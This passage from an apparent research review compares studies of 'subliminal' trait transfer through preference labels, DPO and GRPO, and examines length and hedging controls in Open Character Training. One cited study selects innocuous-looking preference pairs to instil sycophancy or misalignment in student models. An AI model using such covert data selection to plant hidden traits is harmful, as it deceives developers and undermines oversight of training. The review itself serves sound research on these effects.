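In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, told to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as judge. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much these instructions raised the judge's log-probability for each list, then labeled the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one model with DPO on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

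This is a useful control because both models are trained on exactly the same text. The researchers asked each model to name a favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions. The model with the normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped-label model on 96% of the questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. The effects for lions and cats are clear, but the result for pandas is no better than chance.

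The effect was much less consistent when the judge picked a list by writing its choice, as LLM judges normally do. With the animal preference in the instructions only, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the hidden preference. However, we would not expect 0% from two models that differ only by chance. The labels apparently changed the models, but in the wrong direction, so a written verdict may carry unwanted information without carrying the judge's own preference.

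In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a larger test with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the log-probability the judge model gave it. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals. The student acquired its judge's preference in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animal pair, at a 5% false-discovery rate.

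They could also remove the suspected cause while keeping almost everything else. Let $c$ be the average of the two judges' scores for a list and $s$ half the difference between them. They trained students on the reward

$$r=c+\alpha s$$

With $\alpha=1$, each student gets its own judge's score. With $\alpha=0$, both get the same score, so the part specific to the judge's animal disappears. Setting $\alpha=0$ removed the transfer in the two combinations they tested, although the students changed as much overall as before. In one combination, they also replaced the total log-probability with the average per token, which removes the direct effect of length. The transfer remained, so that effect did not explain it.

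The lists had no visible connection to animals, but the judges still responded to surface features. They favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal shifted the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers. These features are still style in a sense, but counting words, headings or hedges would not detect them.

Kim and Choi then made the judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only meaningless lists. Transfer appeared at some point in seven of twelve combinations. By the end it remained in six, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The effects on answers were small. The students' implied choices moved with the judge in three combinations, by at most one percentage point.

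The transfer also seems to depend on the judge and the student being the same model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge came from a different model family. But this dependence may not hold for ordinary preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports DPO experiments on subsets of a public preference dataset, selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment through pairs that look unrelated to either. Every student model showed more of the trait than it did before training or after training on a random subset. The random subset is a good control for the general effects of DPO, but it doesn't rule out that a shared tone or other unmeasured style in the selected pairs caused the increase.

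The comparison between judges suggests a way for the café developer to control for style without listing every feature of it. She could have one judge label the same pairs twice, once for candour and once for general quality, and train a model on each set of labels. A length bias common to both sets would affect both models, so it could explain little of the difference between them. But if the candour instruction itself made the judge favour longer answers, the difference would still include that effect.

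### Which controls Open Character Training reports

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 4B to 8B parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and over-apologetic ones. The persona closest to the café developer's aim is "flourishing", a candid assistant that tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

The method begins with DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answers while following a description of the persona, and the model being trained writes the rejected answers without it. The two answers in a pair can therefore differ in persona, in the writer's ability and in any of GLM's habits, including answer length and hedging. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own reflections and conversations.

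The paper reports several controls, but none holds length or hedging constant. Training includes a supervised term with a weight of 0.1, as in Qian's final model, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When an LLM judge compares the coherence of two answers, the researchers keep only verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped. They also compare the full method with persona instructions, with changes to the model's internal activations, and with the DPO stage alone. The main text describes no matching, regression or audit for length or hedging.

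The fully trained Llama model beat the same model with persona instructions in 89.2% of coherence comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers removes the effect of a judge's preference for the first one, but a judge that favours longer answers will still favour the longer one in either position. Length could therefore account for some of that win rate.

In another test, the model chooses one of two traits to express and a judge identifies which one it chose. A length preference is a less direct problem here because the judge compares traits rather than answers. But style could still influence the verdict if, for example, the judge takes short answers as a sign of confidence. A classifier that identifies personas from the text could also rely partly on length or hedging, which would be reasonable for the over-apologetic persona.

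The multiple-choice benchmarks avoid this problem because the models don't write long answers. These benchmarks give little sign that the candid persona made the models more truthful. With that persona, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 45.9% to 42.9% for Llama and from 54.7% to 47.9% for Qwen, and rose from 43.9% to 44.5% for Gemma. Qwen's score fell just as far with the loving persona, so candour probably didn't cause the drop. Although avoiding misconceptions is different from warning a user about a lease, a persona that sounds more candid isn't necessarily more accurate.

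Maiya and colleagues could separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the model writing it by having GLM write both answers, one with the persona description and one without. The two answers would share GLM's general habits but could still differ in length and hedging, so the pairs would need the same audit as any others.

### The designs compared

None of these experiments trains a model with DPO on pairs matched for both length and hedging, then tests the trait in answers whose length and hedging are also fixed. Puri and Prakash come closest to this training setup, and Han comes closest to this test.

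| Study | What the researchers trained | Treatment of length and hedging | Main result | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and Prakash, harmful advice | Reward models | Nearly equal averages for both | Preference for harm rose from 0% to 88–98% | Reassurance and other unmatched features |
| Same pairs | Language models, DPO | Same | Smaller change in preference; no misaligned answers to eight general questions | Whether the models give harmful advice in the trained fields |
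| Puri and Prakash, politeness | Reward models | Neither matched; both audited | Preference for harm stayed below 10% with the main training method, for both models | Whether politeness, length or hedging caused the changes |
| Han, answer form | Language model, supervised | Length matched by truncation; hedges kept in another version | Form affects how often the model answers | Which feature of form is responsible |
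| Han, warnings | Language model, supervised | Length assigned at test time; hedging not controlled | Style training's loss fell from 22 points to 5 or less | Whether training worked through length |
| Qian | Language model, DPO | Limits on length differences; supervised term; hedging not controlled | Near-equal pairs still shortened answers | How much improvement remains at equal length |
| Magistrali and colleagues | Language model, DPO | Same text with labels swapped | Clear transfer for two of three animals | How written verdicts carry unwanted information |
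| Kim and Choi | Language models, reinforcement learning | Same task under two judges; a per-token reward in one test | Transfer in 17 of 48 combinations | How far the effect extends to ordinary answers |
| *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* | Language models, DPO | Random subset as control | Selected pairs raised the target trait | Whether the selected pairs share a style |
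| Maiya and colleagues | Language models, DPO then supervised | No control in the main text | Personas withstood attempts to break them | How much length and hedging contribute |
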